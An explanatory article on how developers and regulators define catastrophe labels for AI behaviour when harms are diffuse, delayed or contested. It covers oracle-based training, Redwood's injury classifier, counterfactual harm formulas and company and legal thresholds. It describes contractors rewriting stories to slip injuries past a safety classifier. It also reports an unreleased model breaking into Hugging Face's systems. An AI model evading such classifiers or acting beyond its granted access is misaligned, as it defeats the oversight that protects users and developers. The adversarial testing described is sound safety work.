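# Defining catastrophe labels when harms are diffuse, delayed or contested

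## What a catastrophe label is and which harms it does not fit

A catastrophe label marks a piece of an AI system's behaviour as a failure too bad to accept. Developers label examples to train a system away from the behaviour, and evaluators use the labels to count how often a system still produces it. A label may cover one reply from a chatbot, one manoeuvre by a car or a month of conversations. A person who assigns labels is called a rater, and a language model that does so is called a model judge.

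A catastrophe label is used to bring a certain kind of failure to zero or very near it. Most labels in machine learning are used to improve average performance, and a model that sorts 97 photographs in 100 correctly may be good enough. Researchers who developed catastrophe labels mostly had sudden and obvious failures in mind, such as a crash or a death. Many of the harms that people now fear from AI systems are slower, harder to see, or open to dispute, so the label fits them badly.

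### Transcripts and an oracle

In *Learning with catastrophes* (2019, first posted in May 2016), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that nobody is willing to let it happen even once. His example is a self-driving car that speeds up to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian.

In the model, an agent acts in a series of episodes. Each episode produces a transcript of the agent's observations and actions, and a reward between 0 and 1 for how well the agent did its ordinary job. During training, the developers have an oracle, which is any person or process that can determine whether a transcript is catastrophic, such as a quality-assurance analyst. The oracle can judge invented transcripts as well as real ones, so training can begin before the agent has done anything in the world. Once the agent is deployed, there is no time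 to consult the oracle, and a single catastrophic transcript counts as total failure.

Christiano sets two conditions for marking a transcript catastrophic. The agent must have made a catastrophically bad decision, and its observations must be plausible, meaning that people have a right to expect the agent to handle them. A transcript of a self-driving car driving into a crowd in clear daylight meets both conditions. If the car's cameras had fed it pure noise, the transcript would probably fail the plausibility condition, no matter what the car hit.

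Given an oracle, the developers search every possible environment before each real episode for one in which the agent produces a catastrophic transcript. They add that transcript to the training data with a reward of −1, lower than any ordinary reward, and repeat the search until it finds none. Christiano observes that this process converges for a competent learner but that the search is exponentially long. A workable substitute is adversarial training, in which a second system acts as the environment and is rewarded whenever it gets the agent to produce a catastrophic transcript. Both methods depend on the oracle. A human can serve as the oracle for weak systems, but a powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look inoffensive to a human, so Christiano wants to use a team of humans and AI systems that is more competent than the system being trained.

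The model also assumes that some policy (a rule for choosing actions) never produces a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does. In the comments under Christiano's essay, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah showed that this assumption fails if the oracle judges only outcomes, through what the agent observes, and the environment can do anything computable. For any observation the oracle would mark catastrophic, such as a burning hospital, some environment shows it to the agent no matter what the agent does. Every policy fails in that environment, so the problem has no solution.

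Shah saw two solutions. The designer can limit what the environment is able to do, or the oracle can also judge the agent's actions, roughly by asking whether they would knowably cause something bad. Judging actions narrows the promise, because the label then covers only catastrophes that the agent could have foreseen. Another commenter, rmoehn, replied that Christiano's two conditions already provide for this, and gave a reason to want the narrower promise: an agent that had to prevent every catastrophe would devote its resources to foreseeing and preventing them and would neglect its task. They agreed in the end that the oracle has to decide whether the agent is accountable and that the essay should have stated this requirement, so a catastrophe label is partly a judgment of blame even in the simplest model.

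### One function, several uses

A catastrophe label is a yes/no function, c(x, y), where x is what the system received, such as a prompt or a camera feed, and y is what it did in response. The function equals 1 if the behaviour is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) uses this notation and assumes that overseers can evaluate c on any example during training, but that c is too slow or expensive to evaluate on everything the system does afterwards. Human raters might closely examine tens of thousands of outputs, but not hundreds of millions. So the developers train a model to imitate c from the raters' answers and use that instead.

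Developers can use the function in at least five ways, including as a training penalty, as with Christiano's −1, and as an output filter, where the system keeps drawing new outputs until one gets a 0. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that blocking an output may itself be catastrophic in a high-stakes moment with no safe fall-back action.

As a constraint, the function c rules out policies before anyone compares their rewards. This is stricter than a fixed penalty, which a large enough reward can outweigh. Ziegler and colleagues note that c could be included in the ordinary performance score as a very large negative number. They kept the two separate so that methods for finding rare failures could work on the simpler target.

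The remaining uses are in evaluation. As a test metric, the function gives the share of outputs that fail. *SHARP* (2026), a framework for measuring social harm, has three model judges answer yes/no questions about each response and add severity scores, which it scales from 0 to 1. According to its documentation, the scores depend on the choice of judges and are not normative harm labels. When the metric is used as a release condition, the developer sets a maximum and holds back any model that exceeds it. *LLM Harms* (2025), a survey of harms from language models, does not propose a maximum but recommends that every major release be compared with earlier models on each known harm metric.

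All these uses need someone to decide where catastrophe begins, and even close colleagues place the line differently. The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, defines a behaviour as catastrophic if it must never occur in the real world. In a footnote, it gives the destruction of all life on Earth as an example and classes a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian as undesirable but not catastrophic. Christiano had used nearly the same accident in 2016 as an example of a catastrophe.

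### A crisp case: "avoid injuries"

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built the best-documented catastrophe label of this kind, at Christiano's suggestion. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiment, a story generator read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. The fourth sentence counted as a catastrophe if somebody was injured in it. The team chose injury more or less arbitrarily, as something non-experts could recognise and small models could learn. They trained a classifier to filter the generator's sentences.

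Under the written definition, the answer was Yes if, on the most natural reading, the new sentence introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an injury already in the story was worse than it had seemed. The injury had to have started by the end of the sentence and had to be at least as bad as "something that would leave a bruise or a cut". Illness and death counted. A longer document covered edge cases, which were common in fan fiction. Redwood's Buck Shlegeris recalled in *Redwood Research's current project* that damage to skeletons and robots did not count, so raters asked how to treat vampires and the Terminator. In one set of stories, the sentience of some characters was a plot twist.

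Shlegeris also faced the accountability problem. At that earlier stage, the team did not count a missed injury as a failure if the story generator had not understood that anyone was hurt. In one snippet, priests aim deadly spells at a character called Fil, and the continuation reads "A few did. And they were successful." Smaller language models continued the story as if nothing had happened to Fil. Shlegeris was unsure how to define the failures a model should have been able to avoid, and whether it was right to excuse the others at all.

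Raters could answer Yes, No or Unsure. For training, the team treated every Unsure as an injury, because it wanted a cautious classifier. Most training snippets (89%) got only one label. When labels conflicted, the team used a staff member's label if there was one and the most common label otherwise. It broke ties by choosing Yes over Unsure and Unsure over No. More than 100 people labelled snippets, but 25 of them supplied over 95% of the labels. Before labelling, raters had to match ten answers that staff had chosen.

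The label was as precise as its makers could manage, but raters disagreed about it much more often on adversarial examples. Two raters labelled all the test data, and they disagreed on 391 of about 100,000 ordinary snippets (0.39%) and on 10.2% of the adversarial examples. Contractors had produced the adversarial examples by rewriting injurious snippets until the classifier scored them as safe, while trying to keep the injury. In one, a character promises to send a text message about the weather if he manages to wound his enemy, and the final sentence is a text message about snow. A rater must decide whether that message describes an injury. The contractors' instructions pushed them towards such cases. Because of a miscommunication with the labelling company, the test form also had no Unsure option, so raters marked many borderline rewrites as Yes.

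### Errors, base rates and proxies

A false negative is harmful behaviour labelled harmless, and a false positive is harmless behaviour labelled harmful. How much either error matters depends on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are truly harmful.

Redwood's test set shows how the terms work together. Raters marked 2,447 snippets injurious, a base rate of about 2.4%. The first classifier that Ziegler and colleagues tested, before any adversarial training, missed two of them. It also rejected about a quarter of the harmless snippets, or nearly 25,000. Because harmless snippets outnumbered injurious ones forty to one, about ten out of every eleven rejections were mistakes. These mistakes did almost no harm in this task because the generator wrote another sentence in place of a rejected one. Human judges preferred the filtered story 49.3% of the time, where 50% would mean no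 loss in quality. The same error rate would do far more harm in a filter on medical advice.

Because injurious snippets are rare, the raters' disagreement is also large relative to the number of them. The raters disagreed on only 0.39% of snippets, but that is 391 disputed snippets against 2,447 injurious ones, or about one for every six. Four snippets in the whole test set got past at least one of the project's four classifiers, and when the researchers reread them, they judged only one clearly injurious. When classifiers miss so few snippets, the label is not precise enough to grade them.

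Base rates in a labelled collection can differ from those in the world. Injury is rare in ordinary fiction, so the team enriched its first training set with keyword rules (such as "sliced" near "sword" with no mention of "bread"), and 10% of that set was injurious. For much rarer events, false positives threaten the measurement itself. The Alignment Research Center considers a model that hides bad intentions and very rarely slips. If the catastrophe detector raises false alarms about honest models more often than the dishonest model slips, no one can tell the two kinds of model apart from their measured rates.

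When people cannot measure a harm directly, they label an observable proxy instead. In the conference version of the injury paper, Ziegler and colleagues propose two proxies for a failure rate too low to measure well: how often the classifier fails on examples built to defeat it, and how long a person takes to find a new failure. Adversarial training raised that time from 13 to 26 minutes for contractors using Redwood's editing tool. On ordinary snippets, the first classifier missed two injuries, and the three that had adversarial training missed three, two and two. The time to find a failure therefore doubled with no detectable change in the failure rate, perhaps because there were so few failures left to count.

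### Diffuse, delayed and contested harm

Redwood's label worked as well as it did because injuries in short stories satisfy, or nearly satisfy, three assumptions: the harm is contained in a single pair (x, y), a rater can identify it at the time of labelling, and the question of whether an injury occurs has one right answer, even if a hasty reader misses it.

Diffuse harm is made of many small effects, spread over time or over people, none of which is a disaster alone. In *Position*, a paper on language models and well-being, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe reports from families of people harmed by chatbots. The families report weeks of growing reliance, withdrawal from others and lost sleep, sometimes ending in an emergency intervention, but rarely a single catastrophic reply. The assumption that harm lies inside a single pair fails in these cases. Let h(x, y) be the harm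 in one reply, and let T be the severity threshold above which the label applies. If harms simply add, a thousand replies that each do a hundredth of T add up to ten times T, yet c(x, y) = 0 for each. Lowering the threshold to a hundredth of T would label them all, along with a vast amount of ordinary conversation.

In diffuse harm, damage accumulates, and there may be no single event that an overseer could point to as the catastrophe. This differs from taking a small risk many times, where the probability of catastrophe accumulates but the catastrophe is still a single event. For example, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) treats catastrophe as an irreparable mistake and multiplies together the chances of avoiding it in each round. A 99.99% chance of safety per round leaves about a 37% chance of no catastrophe over 10,000 rounds.

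Some definitions of catastrophe exclude diffuse harm. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event" and not a combination of events that is bad in sum. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with an accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions interact and weaken society until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. If that is right, even adding up the separate harms would understate the danger.

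Christiano's later work on low-stakes alignment addresses the same gap from the technical side. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and only the system's average behaviour over long periods matters. Developers can then let the system make mistakes, collect new data and retrain it before the damage builds up. In Christiano's formula, the acceptable loss grows in proportion to ρk√T, where T is the number of decisions, ρ is the largest loss one decision can cause and k is the delay before retraining takes effect. The guarantee is useful only if ρk, the damage possible before a correction, is small compared with everything at stake. Christiano divides alignment roughly into this problem and the problem of handling catastrophes. AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), a podcast interview with the injury paper's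 first author, similarly lists scalable oversight beside catastrophe minimization.

Christiano warns against assuming that low-stakes decisions are safe. Even in a world with so many safeguards that any large change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days, AI systems could do enormous damage if humans did not understand the pieces. Retraining corrects only what the training objective registers as bad, which excludes harms too small for anyone to mark. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on incremental loss of human influence, cites a related point from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2002 that a decline may take a long time to play out and still depend on choices made near its start.

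Delayed harm becomes visible only long after the behaviour that caused it. *LLM Harms* contrasts an invented medical instruction, which a patient might follow within seconds, with effects that accrue over months or years. Bad financial advice can cause this slower kind of harm. *Safe for Whom?* (2025), a method for rating safety for particular users, reserves the top of its seven-point likelihood scale for harm that is virtually certain, and one of its examples is advising someone with no income to take on major debt. The same advice might suit a person with a good salary, so c must depend on x as well as y. A rater who gives the advice a 7 is also making a forecast, because nobody has missed a payment on the day of the conversation.

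Delay therefore breaks the assumption that an oracle can answer in time for training. Developers can wait, predict the answer, or use a proxy. According to Anderson and colleagues, training usually falls back on immediate and plentiful signals, such as engagement or apparent helpfulness, and the model learns to produce those. Low-stakes retraining does not solve this problem, because it also depends on feedback. Christiano concedes that it may take years to learn the facts that determine whether an action was best, and lowers the goal to doing as well as an aligned system in expectation.

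A harm is contested when informed people disagree about whether it happened, what caused it or whether it is bad. *DisaBench* (2026), a test of how language models treat disability, concludes that harm from terminology depends on culture and period, and that universal harm labels miss the norms of particular communities. A word that one group of disabled people has adopted may offend another. *DisaBench* also found harms, such as pity, that people without lived experience of disability tend not to recognise.

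In such cases, c is not a function, because it does not have one value for each pair. In most of the disputes in Redwood's injury project, the raters shared a definition but disagreed about what a sentence meant, so a more careful reader or a longer list of edge cases could often settle the matter. But two people who disagree about whether pity is a harm may both understand the reply, and the developer would learn only which side has more votes by asking a third person.

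A single harm can be diffuse, delayed and contested at once. The reliance that Anderson and colleagues describe builds up over many replies and becomes visible late, and they acknowledge that people dispute what counts as well-being. Fixing one of these problems can also create another. A developer who labels whole months of conversation instead of single replies, to catch a diffuse harm, must wait a month for each label, which makes the harm a delayed one.

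## Writing the definition: harm compared with what, and above what threshold

Raters need a written definition of harm before they can label anything. It has to specify whose interests count, what to compare a person's outcome with, how bad the harm must be, and whether to include reversible harm and harm that is likely but hasn't happened yet. Redwood's injury definition covered all of this in a few lines. For instance, it used the story so far as the baseline and included injuries that heal.

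The definition for an assistant that gives advice about money or health requires the same five choices. The baseline is the hardest, because a user who ends up in debt after following the advice might have ended up in debt without it.

### A formula for harm

The most widely accepted definition of harm in philosophy is the counterfactual comparative account. An action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this account into a formula. Suppose a system took action *a* in situation *x*, and outcome *y* followed. Let *ā* be a default action to compare it with, and let U be the user's utility, a number for how well off the user is. The harm is then

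h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y\* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y)}

The sum runs over every outcome y\* that the default action might have produced. Each term multiplies the probability of that outcome, given what actually happened, by the utility the user lost compared with that outcome. If the user would have done worse under the default, the max makes the term zero, and the gain counts separately as a benefit. Averaging h over an action's possible outcomes gives the action's expected harm in advance.

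To test the formula, take 100 users of an assistant, 50 of whom would do well without it. Under policy A, 80 do well and nobody is worse off than they would be without the assistant. Under policy B, 80 also do well, but 10 users who would have done well without the assistant do badly.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Do well with or without the assistant | 50 | 40 |
| Do well only without it (harmed) | 0 | 10 |
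| Do well only with it (helped) | 30 | 40 |
| Do badly with or without it | 20 | 10 |

Utility U is 1 for a user who does well and 0 for a user who does badly. Policy A has an expected harm of 0 and an expected benefit of 0.3 per user, while policy B has an expected harm of 0.1 and an expected benefit of 0.4. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the change in average utility. That change is 0.3 for both policies, so a developer who compares only average utility cannot distinguish them.

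In Richens and colleagues' medical example, which has the same numbers, a disease kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, but the second kills some who would have lived without it, a tenth of all patients. Richens and colleagues observe that doctors systematically prefer the first.

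They also show how to make a system share that preference by subtracting λh from the utility it maximises, where λ sets its aversion to harm. Policy A scores 0.8 and policy B scores 0.7 when λ = 1, but they tie when λ = 0.

### What records and trials can show

Users' records don't show how many users the assistant harmed, because they record how each user did with the assistant but not how the same user would have done without it. Under policy B, 20 users have bad outcomes. The assistant harmed ten of them, and the other ten would have done badly anyway, but the records may not distinguish the two groups. The formula assigns each of the 20 a harm of 0.5, although each lost either everything or nothing because of the assistant. A rater who marks all 20 as harmed makes ten false positives, and a rater who marks none makes ten false negatives. Under policy A, the rater who marks none would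 be wrong about all 20.

A randomised trial helps with part of this. The developer gives the assistant to some users, chosen at random, and withholds it from others. With enough users, the trial shows that half do well without the assistant and 80% do well with it. It does not show how many users the assistant helped and how many it harmed, because no user is in both groups.

The trial does limit how many users could have been harmed. Let p₀ be the share who do well without the assistant and p₁ the share who do well with it. The share harmed is at least p₀ − p₁, or zero if that is negative, and at most the smaller of p₀ and 1 − p₁. In the example, the limits are 0 and 0.2. As many as 20 users in 100 could have been harmed, if the assistant helped all 50 who would otherwise have done badly and harmed 20 of the others. Policies A and B both fit the trial's results.

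Information about the users can narrow the range. Suppose 20 of the 100 users are beginners, and a trial that reports their results separately shows a success rate of 100% without the assistant and 50% under policy B. The assistant must then have harmed 10 beginners. Among the other 80 users, the number harmed could still be anything from 0 to 10, so the total is between 10 and 20. However, the developer has to think to record who is a beginner, and measuring effects in a small subgroup requires a large trial.

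Any conclusion beyond these limits requires a causal model, an account of how the assistant produces its effects. If the developer knows that the assistant only adds options and never misleads anyone, then nobody is harmed and policy A is the right description. That knowledge comes from outside the trial, so the harm label is only as reliable as the causal model.

### Choosing the baseline

Richens and colleagues let the default action vary with the question. It might be a placebo when judging a medicine, or standard clinical practice when judging whether a doctor was negligent. Another of their examples shows how much the choice matters. Alice has invested $80 and expects to get back $100, with a standard deviation of $100, so she may well lose money. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return her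 $80.

If the default is to leave the investment alone, the clever trade cannot harm her. Multiplying the investment by 20 harms her whenever the return is negative, which happens about 16% of the time. Cancelling harms her whenever the investment would have returned more than $80, about 58% of the time, even though it looks like the cautious choice. If the default is to hold cash, cancelling is harmless, and leaving the investment alone harms her when it returns less than $80, about 42% of the time.

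In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) define harm against a default level of utility rather than a default action. An event harms a person if it causes her to end up below that level. They expect people to disagree about the level, and they consider this a strength of the definition because it shows where a dispute lies. In one of their cases, a hospital's image-reading system overlooks an operable brain tumour and the patient dies. The system is more accurate than human doctors overall, but a human would probably have caught this tumour. The family and the hospital agree on the facts, but the family compares the patient's outcome with a human diagnosis, while the hospital compares it with what the best available policy could have delivered. When a harm is contested in this way, raters at least know which comparison to use if the definition names its baseline.

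A simple comparison also goes wrong when a second cause would have produced the same harm. Beckers and colleagues imagine a military drone that bombs a refugee camp just before a rebel group would have killed everyone in it. A simple comparison finds no harm, because the refugees would have died anyway. Their definition of causation lets an analyst hold some actual facts fixed, including the fact that the rebels killed nobody. With that fact fixed, the refugees would have lived without the bombing, so the bombing harmed them. Richens and colleagues have a separate, path-dependent measure for complicated cases.

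The philosopher Ben Bradley calls the notion of harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and would replace it with better-behaved notions rather than repair it. Beckers and colleagues quote him and respond with a formal definition of when harm has occurred. Their companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), extends the definition to measure how much harm occurred. A label writer can use these definitions without resolving that dispute, but still has to choose the default against which harm is judged.

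AI companies also choose default baselines. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, compares the help a model gives with biological weapons to what 2021 tools offered. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a similar policy, uses a baseline without generative AI. A fixed baseline can reveal risk that builds up across releases. If ten releases in a row each add a tenth of an unacceptable risk, comparing each model only with the one before it shows no problem. But a fixed baseline becomes harder to observe every year, because few people in a trial's control group still use only the tools they had in 2021.

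Both companies also allow a second baseline, which is what other developers have already released. Google DeepMind may accept more risk from a model if similar models with weak safeguards are publicly available. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous system without them, provided that it says so publicly, that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and that it stays more protective than the competitor. As in the drone case, a user whom one chatbot talks into a ruinous decision has still been harmed, even if another chatbot would have done the same an hour later. Comparison with competitors is reasonable for deciding whether a release makes the world more dangerous, but it is a poor rule for labelling behaviour, because several companies could each excuse themselves by pointing at the others.

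### Whose interests

In the formula, U is the utility of the user alone, so an assistant that helps its user defraud a stranger does no harm by this definition. The European Union's AI Act is broader. Article 5 bans certain manipulative systems if they harm the person they influence, another person or a group.

Including more people raises the question of how to combine their outcomes. The worked example compares each user's outcome with their own default, and finds that policy B harms ten people. If U were instead the number of users in the whole population who do well, policy B would do no harm, because 80 users do well under it and only 50 do by default. A definition that refers only to harm to society, or to users as a whole, allows this second reading. If the writer wants losses to some people to count even when others gain, the definition has to specify that raters compare outcomes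 person by person.

### Severity in law and company policy

Laws and company policies rarely contain a formula, but their wording reflects the same choices. The definitions below differ enormously in how much harm they require.

| Definition | Severity | Likely harm or harm done | Single incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, "AI incident" | Any injury or harm to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violation of rights; harm to property, communities or the environment | Harm done | No, a series of events is enough |
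| OECD, "AI hazard" | As for an incident | Harm that could plausibly follow | No |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | One death or serious harm to health; serious harm to property or the environment; irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | Harm done | An incident or malfunction |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | "Significant harm" to a person or group | Either | No, a recital includes harm that builds up |
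| California SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage or loss | Foreseeable and material risk | Yes |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Risk | No, but the harm must be immediate or irremediable |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | "Severe", with no figure | Additional expected harm | No |

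An accident that killed 60 people would meet every definition in the table that sets a number or requires only harm, except the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which has a much higher threshold. OpenAI uses a lower threshold in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote in 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. That framework includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. OpenAI keeps the Preparedness Framework alongside it for the risks it considers most serious.

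The company frameworks apply their thresholds to what a model can do, not to what it has done. For instance, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. Someone labelling transcripts can use the same level of severity, but still needs a rule that connects one piece of behaviour to thousands of deaths.

An amendment published by the New York State Senate repeals the 2025 text of the RAISE Act, the state's law on the most capable AI models, and replaces it with a new article. The governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the final version aligns some key definitions with those in California's law, though other provisions differ markedly.

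OpenAI's wording may change soon, because the company announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and another, Astra, was approaching the framework's highest level for cyber attacks. OpenAI was still using the existing framework on September 1, when it placed Astra at that level in *Path to Astra*.

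### Likely harm and harm done

The OECD uses separate terms for actual and potential harm. An incident has led to harm, and a hazard could plausibly lead to an incident. Article 5 of the EU AI Act combines the two in one clause, which covers manipulation that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

California requires developers to plan for foreseeable and material risks, but the incidents they must report are mostly injuries that have already happened. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), these include loss of control of a model "causing death or bodily injury", and large developers have 15 days from discovery to report them. A model that escapes its controls but injures nobody does not fit that description. New York's amended law defines at least one category of incident by increased risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance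 Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes it as behaviour that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

For training, expected harm is usually a better basis for labels than actual harm. Two users may receive the same reckless investment advice, and one may get lucky. Labels based on outcomes would mark one reply as catastrophic and the other as safe, so the system would be trained on a difference due only to luck. Expected harm avoids this problem but relies on someone's forecast. It also needs its own threshold. Under policy B, each of the 100 users faces an expected harm of 0.1, so a rule that labels only expected harms above 0.2 would label none of these cases, even though ten users lose everything they had at stake.

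### Who requires a single incident

*California SB 53* (2025) limits its definition of catastrophic risk to deaths, injuries or losses from "a single incident" involving a frontier model, the law's term for the most capable AI systems. Suppose an assistant steers ten million people towards slightly worse financial products, and each loses $150 a year. The total of $1.5 billion is over the law's threshold, but the definition does not cover it because no single incident caused it. A lawyer might argue that one faulty software update is a single incident however slowly the losses arrive, but that argument is harder to make about ordinary advice in millions of separate conversations.

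The OECD's definition would cover the case, because it includes a series of events and has no minimum loss. In Europe, Article 5 requires both a process harm, the wrong done by the way a person is influenced, and an outcome harm, the damage that follows. The assistant would meet the first requirement if it used manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distorted people's decisions. The second depends on whether a loss of $150 each is significant. The recital that explains the article includes harms "accumulated over time", so a regulator could add up several years of losses. The Act's definition of a serious incident fits less well, because it describes an incident or malfunction and this assistant may be working as designed.

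OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no single-incident rule, but $1.5 billion is less than a hundredth of the damage it requires. Larger losses would not qualify on size alone, because OpenAI closely tracks a category of risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" compared with older tools, and "instantaneous or irremediable". The last condition means that people feel the harm at once, or that no feasible remedy exists. Slow financial losses are not instantaneous, and refunds might remedy them. A slow harm that nobody can reverse, such as a lasting loss of public trust, could meet this condition, but it would still have to be measurable.

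OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is looser than the California law it is meant to satisfy. OpenAI gives the single-incident figures as an example of what systemic risk includes, so the wording does not rule out diffuse harm, but OpenAI gives no figure for it.

A definition can also leave out harms through its list of types. The OECD sorts harms by what they damage, such as health or property. AI companies mostly sort them by cause, as does California, whose list begins with expert-level help in making or releasing weapons such as chemical ones. Google DeepMind's headings are weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and a combined one for AI research and misalignment. Lists of causes are useful to testers, who can design an evaluation for each cause. But if a chatbot gradually leaves its users isolated and unwell without anyone misusing it, the harm falls under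 health on the OECD's list and has no obvious place on Google DeepMind's, which treats manipulation as a form of misuse.

### The dispute over manipulation

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, included persuasion as a risk category. The company removed it in April 2025, saying that persuasion did not fit the new criteria, which included a definition of severe harm, and that many of its dangers needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". OpenAI would instead rely on its rules for model behaviour and on other measures outside the framework. Fortune (2025) reported that these included terms of service restricting the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and monitoring for violations after release.

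Five months later, in September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite and added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation, meaning a level of ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. The April 2026 version keeps it. A model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts "over the course of interactions", and this could reasonably result in additional expected harm at severe scale. Of the company thresholds discussed here, only this one explicitly describes an effect that builds up over many exchanges. Google DeepMind (2026) argued that measuring how well and how readily models manipulate makes it possible to design better-targeted safeguards.

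Despite this difference, both frameworks give less weight to harms that arrive slowly. OpenAI can leave a risk out of its tracked categories for this reason. Google DeepMind, which calls its level exploratory and the research behind it nascent, recommends only moderate security for models that reach it, on the grounds that the harm would arrive slowly and society could defend itself.

OpenAI has since partly reversed this change. Its 2026 governance framework lists harmful manipulation, including election interference and influence operations, as a systemic risk. The framework sets detailed capability tiers for cyber attacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI says that monitoring after release may address manipulation risks better than testing models beforehand.

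That argument has some force for influence operations, where the damage depends on who runs the campaign and how many people it reaches, and a test before release can't observe either. OpenAI's earlier point about societal solutions is a weaker reason for exclusion, because it concerns who should fix the problem rather than how bad it is. Pandemics also need a societal response, and OpenAI tracks biological risks. Both companies still need labels, Google DeepMind for test conversations before release and OpenAI for real conversations afterwards.

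### How high to set the threshold

High numerical thresholds have practical advantages. Officials are more likely to agree on a death count than on whether harm was "significant". Developers can tell in advance what the law requires, and regulators can show that a developer broke it. A high threshold also keeps staff from spending their time on thousands of minor complaints. OpenAI defends its own figure by saying that a high bar gives the most severe risks attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety measures cover many lesser harms.

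These advantages are greatest after the event. Before it, someone has to estimate whether a model will contribute to 50 deaths, and that estimate can be imprecise even though the threshold is exact. California's definition also requires that the model "materially contribute", a causal judgment that no individual record can settle. When OpenAI cannot rule out that a model is over a threshold, it sometimes treats the model as over it, much as Redwood treated every Unsure as an injury. This caution weakens the protection against false alarms that a high threshold was supposed to provide.

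Numerical thresholds also suit harms that are easy to count, such as deaths and financial losses, better than harms with no agreed unit, such as dependence on a chatbot or a decline in trust. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, criticised OpenAI for downgrading and excluding key risk areas, and objected that the framework covers only failures that someone has already named and can measure. The Hugging Face breach supports part of that criticism. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI had underestimated what the model responsible could do and so was not monitoring it.

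A developer can reserve a high threshold for stopping a release and use a lower one to decide what to record and investigate. Google DeepMind took a step in this direction in April 2026, when it added "tracked" levels for risks of significant but not severe harm. These levels cover weapons of mass destruction and misalignment, but manipulation still has only the higher level, so a model whose influence on its users is significant but not severe crosses no threshold in the framework.

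## Choosing what to label: one step, a whole episode or a running total

To apply a severity threshold, a developer must first choose the labelling unit, which is the thing that receives the label. A 10% limit on financial losses, for example, could apply to one trade, a month of trading, or everything since the customer opened the account. A developer who labels single actions knows exactly which behaviour to train away but may miss harm that builds up. That harm is easier to see when the unit is a whole episode or a running total, though it is then harder to tell which action to change.

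### Blocking decisions as labels

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, collected labels for single actions as a by-product of supervision. Their agents learned Atari video games by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. A human watched every frame of a slowed-down game and could block an action before it took effect. When the human blocked an action, the agent made a safe move instead and received a penalty in place of its reward. The researchers stored each situation and proposed action with the human's decision to block it or not, and these decisions were the catastrophe labels. After four and a half hours, they trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the human. The Blocker then supervised another 12 to 24 hours of play at full speed.

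A catastrophic action was, in principle, anything the overseer considered unacceptable under any circumstances, but in practice the researchers chose one outcome for each game. These outcomes were moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level of Road Runner.

Saunders and colleagues call these locally avoidable catastrophes, because the agent can avoid them by changing course just before they happen. In Pong, for example, the paddle can turn back at the edge of the forbidden zone. They did not use losing a point as a catastrophe, because the critical error often comes hundreds of frames earlier and no last-moment move can save the point. An overseer needs no skill at the game to recognise imminent danger, but must understand how play will unfold to spot the earlier error. Similarly, raters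 of financial advice can easily block a suggestion to borrow against a house and bet the money on one share, but would find it harder to block the first of many slightly unsuitable trades.

Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight from the human and then the Blocker, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. The Pong Blocker also stopped an agent trained to seek out the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, where the bird could die in more varied ways, the death rate fell from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000.

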